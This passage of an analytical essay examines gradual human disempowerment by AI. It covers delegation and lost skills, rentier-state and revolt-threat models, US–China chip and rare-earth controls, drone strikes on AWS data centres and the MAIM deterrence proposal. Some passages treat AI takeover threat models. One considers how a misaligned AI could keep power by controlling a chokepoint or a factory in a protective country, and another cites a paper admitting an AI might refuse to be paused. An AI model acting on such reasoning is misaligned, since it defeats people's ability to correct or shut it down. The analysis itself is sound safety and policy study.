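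The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, raised a different doubt. Cowen asked when humans had ever been in control, and thought AI systems in different countries would be unlikely to band together against people. He expected checks and balances to continue. Mowshowitz answered that the theory doesn't require AI systems to cooperate. Nobody controlled past societies either, but the people whose choices shaped them had human needs, and could replace a system that failed them badly enough. Rivalry between humans has done little for monkeys, and competing AI systems might likewise check each other without protecting people.

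### Formal and effective control

The paper's main answer to the objection depends on the difference between having the right to decide and being able to decide. Someone has formal control of an institution if its rules give their orders authority. They have effective control if they can find out what is happening, work out what to do about it, and get the result they want.

Suppose a finance minister learns that an AI system has been steering public money towards data centres and away from hospitals. She has the legal power to stop it. But the same system supplies her figures, drafts her alternatives and forecasts their effects, and it predicts that stopping would cause a recession. If she gives the order anyway, software has to carry it out, because the department let most of its staff go years ago. Nobody has disobeyed or threatened her, and the forecasts may even be honest.

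Max Weber described a milder version of this problem a century ago. He compared a minister facing his trained officials to an amateur facing experts, and thought officials protected their position by keeping their knowledge secret. But human officials use the hospitals too, and ministers can consult rival experts. The minister with the AI system would be worse off if no person could follow its reasoning and every rival adviser was also an AI.

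*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, explains why she might end up in that position. Its example is two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AI. One has a team study each recommendation before acting on it, while the other simply follows its AI. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

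A careful firm can lose its influence without going bankrupt if careless firms grow faster. Suppose careful and careless firms each start with half the economy, and the careful ones grow by 5% a year while the careless ones grow by 15%. After twenty years the careful firms are more than two and a half times as large as they were, but their share of the economy has fallen to about 14%.

This argument doesn't fully answer the objection, because a government can change the rules for every firm. If it required them all to review their trades, careful firms would no longer be at a disadvantage. The argument is stronger between countries, because no police force can make them all obey the same rule, and a country that insisted on human review could fall behind, like an army whose officers had to approve every shot. So the theory depends heavily on rivalry between states, and it would be much weaker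 if the main powers could agree on limits and check that everyone kept to them.

People may also lose the skills they would need to take a job back. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen in a government that relies on AI. Officials delegate more because human deliberation looks slow and expensive compared with an algorithm. They then get less practice and become worse at the work, which makes further delegation look sensible. Eventually nobody can competently challenge the system's decisions. The paper offers this as a theory and doesn't measure how quickly it happens.

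### Whether people would stand by

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for treating society as passive. He points out that the feedback loops in both papers only make things worse. He expects resistance to grow as AI spreads, and thinks people are unlikely to lose power gradually without at least some attempts at serious revolt.

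Some of that resistance has begun. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and the 2023 strike in which American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers whose jobs AI threatens now are often highly skilled, and he thinks this may help them organise. He also expects the outcome to differ between countries. The European Union might soften the effects with its labour laws and welfare states, and the Chinese Communist Party might restrict what AI is allowed to do.

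His older examples are less encouraging. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. The government made machine-breaking punishable by death and sent thousands of soldiers against them, choosing to protect the machines rather than the workers. Jedlička himself predicts that people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a powerful bloc that defends it.

The coercion objection therefore has a gap. Humans who command the army can reverse a change only if they want to, and they may be the ones who gain from it. But a government that deliberately protects the winners is still in control. Humans would lose control altogether only if even the winners could no longer change course.

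### States that live on oil

Drago and Laine compare states that might one day run on AI profits to what political scientists call rentier states, which live on rents from a resource, usually oil, and need few workers to produce that income. They say powerful people look after everyone else because ordinary people produce taxes and profits, and because ordinary people can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI to undermine both reasons. They call the result the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that afflicts many oil states.

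Drago and Laine also suggest watching the share of public revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies. Company taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies' share rose to levels like oil's in those two countries, they would conclude that the curse was taking hold.

The best-known early study of the resource curse is *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities didn't. He found at least tentative support for three explanations. Governments with oil money could keep taxes low and hand out favours, they could pay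 for stronger security forces, and their economies grew without the social changes that elsewhere led people to demand democracy.

After another decade of research, Ross (2013) concluded in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that there was robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. This doesn't necessarily mean that oil turns democracies into dictatorships.

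Other researchers have found weaker evidence that oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, followed countries over time and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three common measures of democracy and civil liberties. Treisman (2010), in *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, found that in countries with an established oil industry, even a large rise in mineral income changes the political system very little. He thought fears that oil would condemn Russia to authoritarian rule were exaggerated. Russia has become much more authoritarian since then, but that doesn't show that oil was the cause.

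Norway is an exception to the resource curse. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and it has saved over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine attribute its success to excellent government alone, but they warn that few states are as democratic, capable and free of corruption. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway differs from the Congo, their contrasting example, in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference.

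Drago and Laine take a closer comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s. Each then had one ruler for decades and earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan fought a communist-backed rebellion in the province of Dhofar during his first years in power.

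These cases suggest that being needed is neither necessary nor sufficient for decent treatment. Oman's government didn't need its citizens' taxes but provided for them anyway. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who have mostly stopped working and couldn't fight. Qatar can't function without foreign workers, who make up more than nine-tenths of its workforce, but it gives them no political rights. Slave-owners also needed their slaves, and still mistreated them. The danger of rebellion protected the Omanis, and the vote protects pensioners. The claim that states neglect people they don't need is too simple, but it might become true if AI made revolt hopeless and the vote meaningless.

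Oil states also differ from a state that runs on AI because they still need human soldiers and officials. An oil-rich ruler who neglects the public still has to keep his army happy. The research therefore shows what happens when a government needs its people less, but not what would happen if it didn't need them at all.

### Why rulers have given people the vote

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built the standard model of how the threat of revolt wins political rights, first in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) and later in a book. In the model, a rich elite rules, and the poor can overthrow it only when they manage to organise. The elite can then use force, promise to share its wealth, or give the poor the vote. The poor know that the elite may break a promise once the danger has passed. The vote is worth more to them because it lets them keep claiming their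 share when they are no longer organised.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. The poor get 40 a year when the elite shares nothing and 80 when it shares as much as it can. A revolution would leave them with 60 a year, because it would destroy part of the economy. Let q be the fraction of years in which they are able to revolt. If the elite shares only in those years, the poor receive on average

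80 × q + 40 × (1 − q).

This is more than 60 only if q is above one half. If the poor can revolt in nine years out of ten, the elite's promises are worth 76, and it can stay in power by paying them welfare. If they can revolt in only one year out of ten, the promises are worth 44, so the poor will revolt when they get the chance unless the elite gives them something more lasting, such as the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the constant threat from a strong workers' movement may be why imperial Germany built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

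If q falls to zero, the elite has no reason to share anything. AI could reduce q to zero by spotting organisers early and supplying police who never hesitate. It would also make crackdowns less damaging to the economy, which would no longer depend on the protesters' labour.

Britain fits the model quite well. Lord Grey, the prime minister who widened the franchise in 1832, said openly that he was reforming to prevent a revolution. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that reformers won more seats near the sites of the recent Swing riots, in which farm workers had smashed threshing machines. But most countries gave women the vote without fearing that women would overthrow the government. Rulers have also widened the franchise to win elections, to reward people for their part in a war, or because they thought it was right. So people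 could still have rights in a world without any threat of revolt, but those rights would depend more on their rulers' goodwill.

Drago and Laine don't think the threat of revolt offers much protection even now. A ruler who gives in to the public can return to repression later, and surveillance and cheap drones would make the next uprising easier to stop. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the right to vote lasts longer than a promise, but the elite may still take it back in a coup, so a right won through the threat of revolt might not survive if that threat disappeared for good.

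### Measuring lost control

People often delegate without losing control. A patient who lets a surgeon operate can change surgeons, and a country that buys its grain abroad can usually plant more at home. Sienicki and Sienicki say that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. The second condition is very hard to establish in advance, because it concerns everything people might do in the future.

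It is easier to check whether people could take back a particular task today.

| Question | Delegation people can revoke | Control people have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the facts? | an office with its own data | only the system under review |
| Who could do the work instead? | trained staff who still practise it | nobody, or people who retired years ago |
| Who carries out an order to stop? | people outside the system | the system itself |
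| What does stopping cost? | money and delay | something no government would give up |

A government could test much of this by running one department without AI for a week. It could also check whether officials actually review the AI's recommendations. If an official approves 999 of every 1,000, the AI may be excellent or the official may have stopped reading them. Airport X-ray software sometimes inserts a false image of a weapon to test whether screeners notice it. An inspector could similarly plant bad recommendations, and if officials caught only two of every hundred, their control would be almost entirely formal.

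Researchers have barely begun to measure disempowerment across a whole society. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people's influence with a number from 0 to 1, but only as shorthand, and they note that it doesn't show how influence is divided among people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even for military systems alone, researchers still need a framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It warns that people may not detect small losses of control until they have given up their authority.

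*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes formal measures of human power, based on how wide a range of goals each person can achieve. The measures are meant to guide an AI system's choices, and the paper doesn't apply them to a real society. They capture what Bales calls power-to but leave out people's influence over one another's power. A well-kept population with many pleasant options might therefore score highly while having no say in its government. The paper also acknowledges that an AI pursuing this objective might sometimes refuse to let people pause it.

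The largest study of real behaviour so far is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud. Douglas and Duvenaud also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The four researchers searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where it might distort a user's beliefs, replace their judgement of what matters, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were much more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. The rate rose over the study period. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, which suggests that market pressure may not correct the problem.

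The study measures what happens to individuals in conversations, so it can't show whether a ministry could still overrule its software. Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two might be connected. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster and their members increasingly adopt the AI's judgements, important work could drift away from human values while humans still appear to be doing it. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same organisations for years and record how often people overrule the AI and whether they can still do the work without it.

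## Control of the chip supply

People can lose influence by coming to depend on AI, and AI depends on chips that very few companies can make. Since October 2022 the United States has used this dependence against China by restricting sales of the best AI chips, and the best machines for making them, to Chinese buyers. The restrictions are meant to slow China's AI development and limit its military uses of AI. The US government has done this without using or threatening physical force against China, so the case helps test whether power can come from controlling what other people need.

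### From lithography machines to data centres

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips but has no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the chips on silicon discs, using lithography machines that print the circuits with patterned light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light is best for printing the finest circuits, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. The processor is then packaged with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Data-centre owners install thousands of these packages and use them or rent them out.

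The table below gives market shares from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), with approximate 2025 figures added for memory and cloud computing.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Share | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | none; EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop |
| Making advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung | about 90% and 10% of contract manufacturing in 2020 | older machines, at a higher cost per chip |
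| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | nearly all, with SK Hynix at about 60% | Chinese makers are trying to catch up |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | over 90% of data-centre graphics processors in the early 2020s | AMD, Google, Huawei and others |
| Renting out computing power | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | about 60% of the cloud market | many smaller providers |

A large market share creates a chokepoint only if buyers can't soon replace the supplier. Lithography, advanced manufacturing and memory are chokepoints by this standard. Nvidia's position is weaker than its share suggests, because other companies can design AI chips, though most of them, like Nvidia, need TSMC to make the chips. Access is hardest to deny at data centres, since a customer turned away by Amazon can rent from a smaller company in another country.

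Manufacturers can get around even ASML's monopoly by exposing each disc several times on older lithography machines. This method can print very fine circuits, but it takes longer and spoils more chips. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC used it to make an advanced processor for a Huawei phone that went on sale in 2023.

### Weaponised interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how businesses unintentionally create hubs that governments then exploit. Companies tend to join the network with the most members or buy from the supplier with the most experience, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. For example, about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT, a messaging service for payments between banks, in 1977. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries used it, and a bank that left would have had trouble reaching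 the others.

A government with authority over a network hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the general idea as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

A government needs both the hub on its territory and laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The American government could watch much of the world's internet traffic, but it had no legal means of making its internet companies cut other countries off. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, yet the European Union could use it against others only when all the member states agreed on sanctions. Some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, has too many sellers for any one government to control the supply.

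The chip industry's hubs are in several countries. The United States claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology, and the Dutch company ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in California. But the United States needs other governments to enforce its export controls. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 by not licensing their export. Japan and the Netherlands restricted some older chipmaking equipment only in the second half of 2023, and Chinese factories bought a great deal of it before then.

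Farrell and Newman also predicted that governments would respond by making themselves less dependent. In 2018 the United States barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE soon had to halt its main operations. The US government lifted the ban after a few months, but the episode seems to have persuaded China's leaders that they needed their own chip industry.

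### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry and colleagues think governments could use the chip supply for much more than competing with China, for example to find out who is training powerful AI and to stop those who break safety rules. They argue that four properties make compute a better means of control than the other things AI developers need, such as data, algorithms and skilled people.

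- Governments can detect it. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. One estimate put the number of data centres drawing more than 100 megawatts at only about 140 worldwide in 2023.
- Its owner can exclude others from it. Two people can't use the same computing power at once, and the owner can disconnect anyone who breaks in. A published algorithm can spread to everyone, and the American government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict an important method of encryption.
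- Inspectors can count chips and measure how fast they are.
- A few companies dominate its supply.

These advantages are greatest while a developer is training a model. Running one copy of the finished model takes far less compute, so someone who stole it could run it on machines that no inspector would notice. Better algorithms also reduce the compute a given ability requires, and some small, specialised models could be dangerous. Sastry and colleagues add that whoever controlled the world's compute would hold a great deal of power, and they recommend that governments leave small users alone.

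### Restrictions on both sides

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, began requiring licences to sell China the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for China that stayed just within the limits, and a year later BIS tightened the limits to cover those too. The Chinese government has imposed restrictions of its own.

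| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2023 | extends its controls to weaker AI chips | requires licences to export gallium and germanium, used in some chips |
| December 2024 | adds high-bandwidth memory | bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | raises tariffs, and requires licences for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip | raises tariffs, and requires licences to export seven rare earths and magnets made from them |
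| September–October 2025 | extends some controls to firms majority-owned by blacklisted companies | announces much wider rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | suspends that extension for a year | suspends the wider controls and the 2024 ban for about a year |
| January 2026 | offers to consider licences for the H200, a better chip | goes on to restrict H200 imports |
| November 2026 | limits the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies | threatens countermeasures |

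The H200 decision was a large concession, although the chip is two generations behind Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

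But the Chinese government then kept most of the chips out. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers had American licences but hardly any chips were arriving. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August, and James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company would have to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. By November, according to Financial Express, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

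Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them and gave no reason. China had already turned away most of the chips by then, according to a Georgetown University researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

This weakened the controls as a source of leverage, because a supplier can't get much by threatening to withhold something the buyer's government is already rejecting. It also exposed a conflict between keeping a rival behind, which calls for refusing to sell, and keeping it dependent, which calls for continuing to sell. American policy has switched between the two.

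### Chips that never enter China

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on them in a country such as Malaysia. BIS had advised that its rules didn't cover the service of providing computing power.

In mid-November BIS (2026) announced a rule to close this gap. Suppliers need a licence to provide chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a company with a Chinese parent access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The same limit applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because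 of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can apply even to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to a customer it restricts. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

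American police can't search a data centre in Malaysia, so the rule depends on chip sellers asking data centres who their customers are, and on data centres answering honestly. The US government can threaten to deny future chips to a data centre that breaks the rule, and to restrict imports from a country that tolerates evasion. These threats are coercion by Schelling's test, because they work only if the data centre or the country decides to comply. They work best while Nvidia's next chip is much better than anything else on sale.

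The rule also needs to hold up in American courts. WilmerHale, a law firm, notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The firm also sees signs of a split within the government, since BIS's announcement said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Earlier, the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

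### Smuggling and the gap between models

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that the number for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the low figure is more than ten times the limit in the new rule on renting. Huawei also obtained advanced chips less directly. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made chip inside one of its AI processors, although American rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

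The controls haven't stopped Chinese companies from building good models. Epoch AI found early in 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

A rough calculation suggests that a complete cut-off would have produced a larger gap. Suppose two countries start level, and every year better algorithms double what each can do with a given chip. One country also doubles its number of chips every year, while the other can't add any. The first country's effective computing power then quadruples each year, while the second's doubles. After three years the first has eight times as much as the second, which has only reached the level the first had after 18 months, so the lag is 18 months and still growing.

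The measured gap is much smaller, partly because the cut-off was never complete. Chinese companies had stocks of older chips, bought weaker ones legally, rented and smuggled others, and used domestic chips. Chinese developers could also train their models on the outputs of American models, which would narrow the gap in test scores without extra hardware.

The gap doesn't show how much the controls achieved, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A chip shortage may limit the number of copies a country can run more than the quality of its best model. In Karnofsky's argument, for example, the danger comes from hundreds of millions of copies, and a country with few chips couldn't run nearly that many, even if its model were excellent.

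Chinese-made chips will probably weaken the controls further. According to James, they already dominated China's market by August 2026. The controls helped create demand for them, since Chinese companies that could no longer rely on Nvidia had a strong reason to buy from Huawei even when its chips were worse. But Huawei still needs advanced manufacturing and memory, and the American controls cover equipment and supplies for both.

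### China's restrictions on rare earths

Rare earths are a group of metals used in, among other things, the small, powerful magnets that cars, missiles and robots need. The ores are fairly common, but China does about 90% of the world's refining and makes a similar share of the magnets. Other countries let much of their industry close because Chinese suppliers were cheaper.

When China began requiring export licences in April 2025, manufacturers abroad ran short of magnets within weeks. Ford stopped production at a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it couldn't get enough. The two governments then reached a deal in which China agreed to approve more exports and the United States lifted new restrictions on products such as chip-design software. When China announced much wider controls in October, the United States again suspended one of its own measures in return for China delaying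 them.

The United States and China used their chokepoints differently. The American chip controls were mainly denial, meant to keep China from having the chips whatever it did. Like brute force, they did not need China's agreement, though they destroyed nothing and took nothing China already had. China's rare-earth controls were mostly coercion, because China offered to relax them if the United States made concessions. They met Schelling's conditions well, since the Americans knew what China wanted and could expect the magnets to arrive once they agreed.

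China could still use this threat after the new American rule on renting. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes an economist who said China needed to hold off on reimposing rare-earth controls, and reports that China's suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire in late November. Using the threat could end the trade truce. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already expected the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to strain relations.

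China's advantage should also shrink as other countries build refineries and magnet factories. Trump predicted that the United States would catch up within ten months, but the newsletter Trade War reported scepticism about this. These plants usually take years to plan and build. They are still far easier to copy than an EUV machine, so China's chokepoint may not last as long as the one on EUV machines.

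### Whether control of supply rests on force

This history can be read as support for the coercion objection. Nvidia is one of the most valuable companies in the world, but it obeys export law because the American government can fine it, seize its goods and imprison its executives. The government can also imprison smugglers. China has not seized TSMC's factories, partly because the United States might fight for Taiwan, and the Dutch government restricts ASML's sales at the request of the United States, which helps defend the Netherlands. On this reading, a company or an AI system that owned a chokepoint would keep it only as long as some state protected its property.

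The other reading treats control of infrastructure as a source of power in its own right. The political economist Susan Strange used "structural power" to mean the ability to shape the conditions under which others act, without giving them orders. Herrera (2026) applies Strange's theory to AI in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* and locates this power in control of finance, supply chains, cloud platforms and technical standards, as well as in ownership of models or data.

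Military strength doesn't explain who had the advantage at each stage. China has a far larger army than the Netherlands but can't get an EUV machine. The United States has the world's strongest armed forces, but they didn't help Ford when it ran out of magnets. Using force might even have destroyed what each side wanted. An army that captured TSMC's factories would still need engineers to run them and ASML to supply spare parts, and, as Schelling pointed out, brute force can't make people work.

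The two readings are largely compatible. Force helps explain why companies obey their governments and why nobody steals the factories. It doesn't explain why a factory in Taiwan gives its customers' governments so much influence over China. That influence depends on how long China would need to replace the factory. The coercion objection is therefore right that control of supply must be protected by force, but wrong if it implies that the side with more force will always have more power.

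This kind of power would be useful but precarious for an AI company or a misaligned AI. If it ran the only factory for something that every government needed, officials might hesitate to act against it, as the Pentagon was reluctant to give up Claude immediately. But the United States could send police to seize a refinery in Texas, which it couldn't do in China without starting a war. The owner would be safer if the factory were useless without its cooperation or were in a country willing to protect it.

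Supply controls would also be a slow way to stop an AI system that was already running. Cutting off new chips limits how fast the system can grow, but leaves it the chips it has. If a fifth of those failed each year and none were replaced, it would still have about half of them after three years. A government that needed to stop it sooner would have to shut down or destroy the machines.

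## Attacking or shutting down data centres

Destroying a data centre stops the machines inside it at once, whereas cutting off the supply of new chips leaves existing machines running. Many people who doubt that AI could take over argue that, however clever a system is, people can switch off or blow up the computers it runs on. A government could also disable or destroy the computers that run a rival country's AI.

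### The drone strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, a fire broke out at an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing arm, soon confirmed that drones had hit two of its facilities there and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Reuters called the attack the first known military action to disrupt a major American technology company's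 data centre, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

AWS has three physically separate zones in the UAE so that one can take over if another fails. *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026) reports that the strikes badly impaired two of them, while the third kept running with some problems. Customers had trouble with rented servers, storage and databases. Several large Emirati banks had outages at about the same time, though The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) said it was unclear whether the damage had caused them.

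AWS first estimated that restoring power and connections would take at least a day. In April, its Bahrain region lost a second zone and went completely offline. On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and said it would next give an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

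Backup systems protect best against accidents that happen separately. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, all three would fail in the same year about once in a million years. In a war, the failures would not be independent, because the same enemy can attack all three zones in a week. Guards and fences keep out intruders but not drones, and data centres are too large to hide.

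The strikes put several data centres out of action, but most customers restored their backups in other regions and carried on working. The strikes are weaker evidence about the largest AI projects, which need a huge number of chips working together and can't easily find that much spare capacity elsewhere. An attacker could interrupt one of those projects more easily than get rid of a program that can run in many places.

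### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A year before the strikes, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace between AI powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the training-data supplier Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack because each could destroy the other in return.

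*Superintelligence Strategy* warns of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing better AI. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times as fast overall, a decade of development would take a year.

If an American project reached this point, the Chinese government would have reason to fear either that the Americans would lose control of their AI, which would endanger everyone, or that they would keep control and use it to dominate China. Either outcome would give the Chinese government a reason to sabotage the project, and the American government would have the same reasons to sabotage a Chinese one. If both sides understand this, neither should start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position, whether or not they realise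 it.

They describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks. The last column below adds what the target would probably notice.

| Step | Examples | What the target would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | nothing |
| Covert sabotage | stealing a model, or quietly making a training run go badly | a disappointing model |
| Open cyberattack | disabling a data centre or its power plant, or deleting code | an attack, and perhaps who was behind it |
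| Physical attack | striking a data centre or its power plant | destroyed buildings |
| Wider hostilities | attacking many data centres, or threatening things unrelated to AI | a war, or the threat of one |

They expect the lower steps to be enough for states, so physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. But nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and could raise a project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and an enemy could sabotage the site during the years of construction. Even so, the UAE was considering underground data centres after the Iranian strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

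The historical precedents cited for such attacks are mixed. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching. In the early 1960s the American government seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. So states do consider preventive attacks, but they may decide against them even when the stakes are very high.

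### What deterrence would need

Wrecking a data centre is brute force, but MAIM is meant to work earlier, by persuading a government not to start a project. This makes it coercion, which requires much more than brute force does.

Hendrycks and colleagues say each side's readiness to sabotage the other must be common knowledge, so that both sides know about it and know that the other knows. The steps on the escalation ladder must be clear, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Both sides must also stay vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences because a country that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding not to fortify data centres. They also propose building large data centres far from cities, keeping AI chips away from reckless regimes, and using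 inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

Secret sabotage, which its proponents favour because it causes little diplomatic trouble, works poorly as a deterrent. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the victim may put the failure down to bad luck. The sabotage could delay the project, but it can't deter a government that doesn't know it happened.

The threat of sabotage is also less likely to deter a government when the potential gain from its project is large. Suppose a government values success at 100 and the project costs it 10. If the only penalty for being caught is losing the project, it should go ahead unless it expects sabotage to succeed more than 90% of the time. If sabotage is less likely to succeed than that, rivals would have to threaten something else the government values, which is the top step of the escalation ladder and the one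 most likely to lead to war.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were defeat. A government willing to take that risk might well accept the risk of sabotage too.

### Objections to MAIM

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its computers are doing. A dangerous advance might come from a better algorithm running in an existing data centre. The paper responds that most AI companies are easy to spy on, and that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems might eventually do the inspections, examining code on site and reporting only whether it broke the agreed limits.

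Nobody has this kind of inspection working yet. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, expect that a deadly AI accident will push the American and Chinese leaders into an emergency agreement. But in an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris says today's technology couldn't confidently verify that China had stopped. Spying could also get harder. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect their models from terrorists and criminals, and good protection would also keep out many foreign spies.

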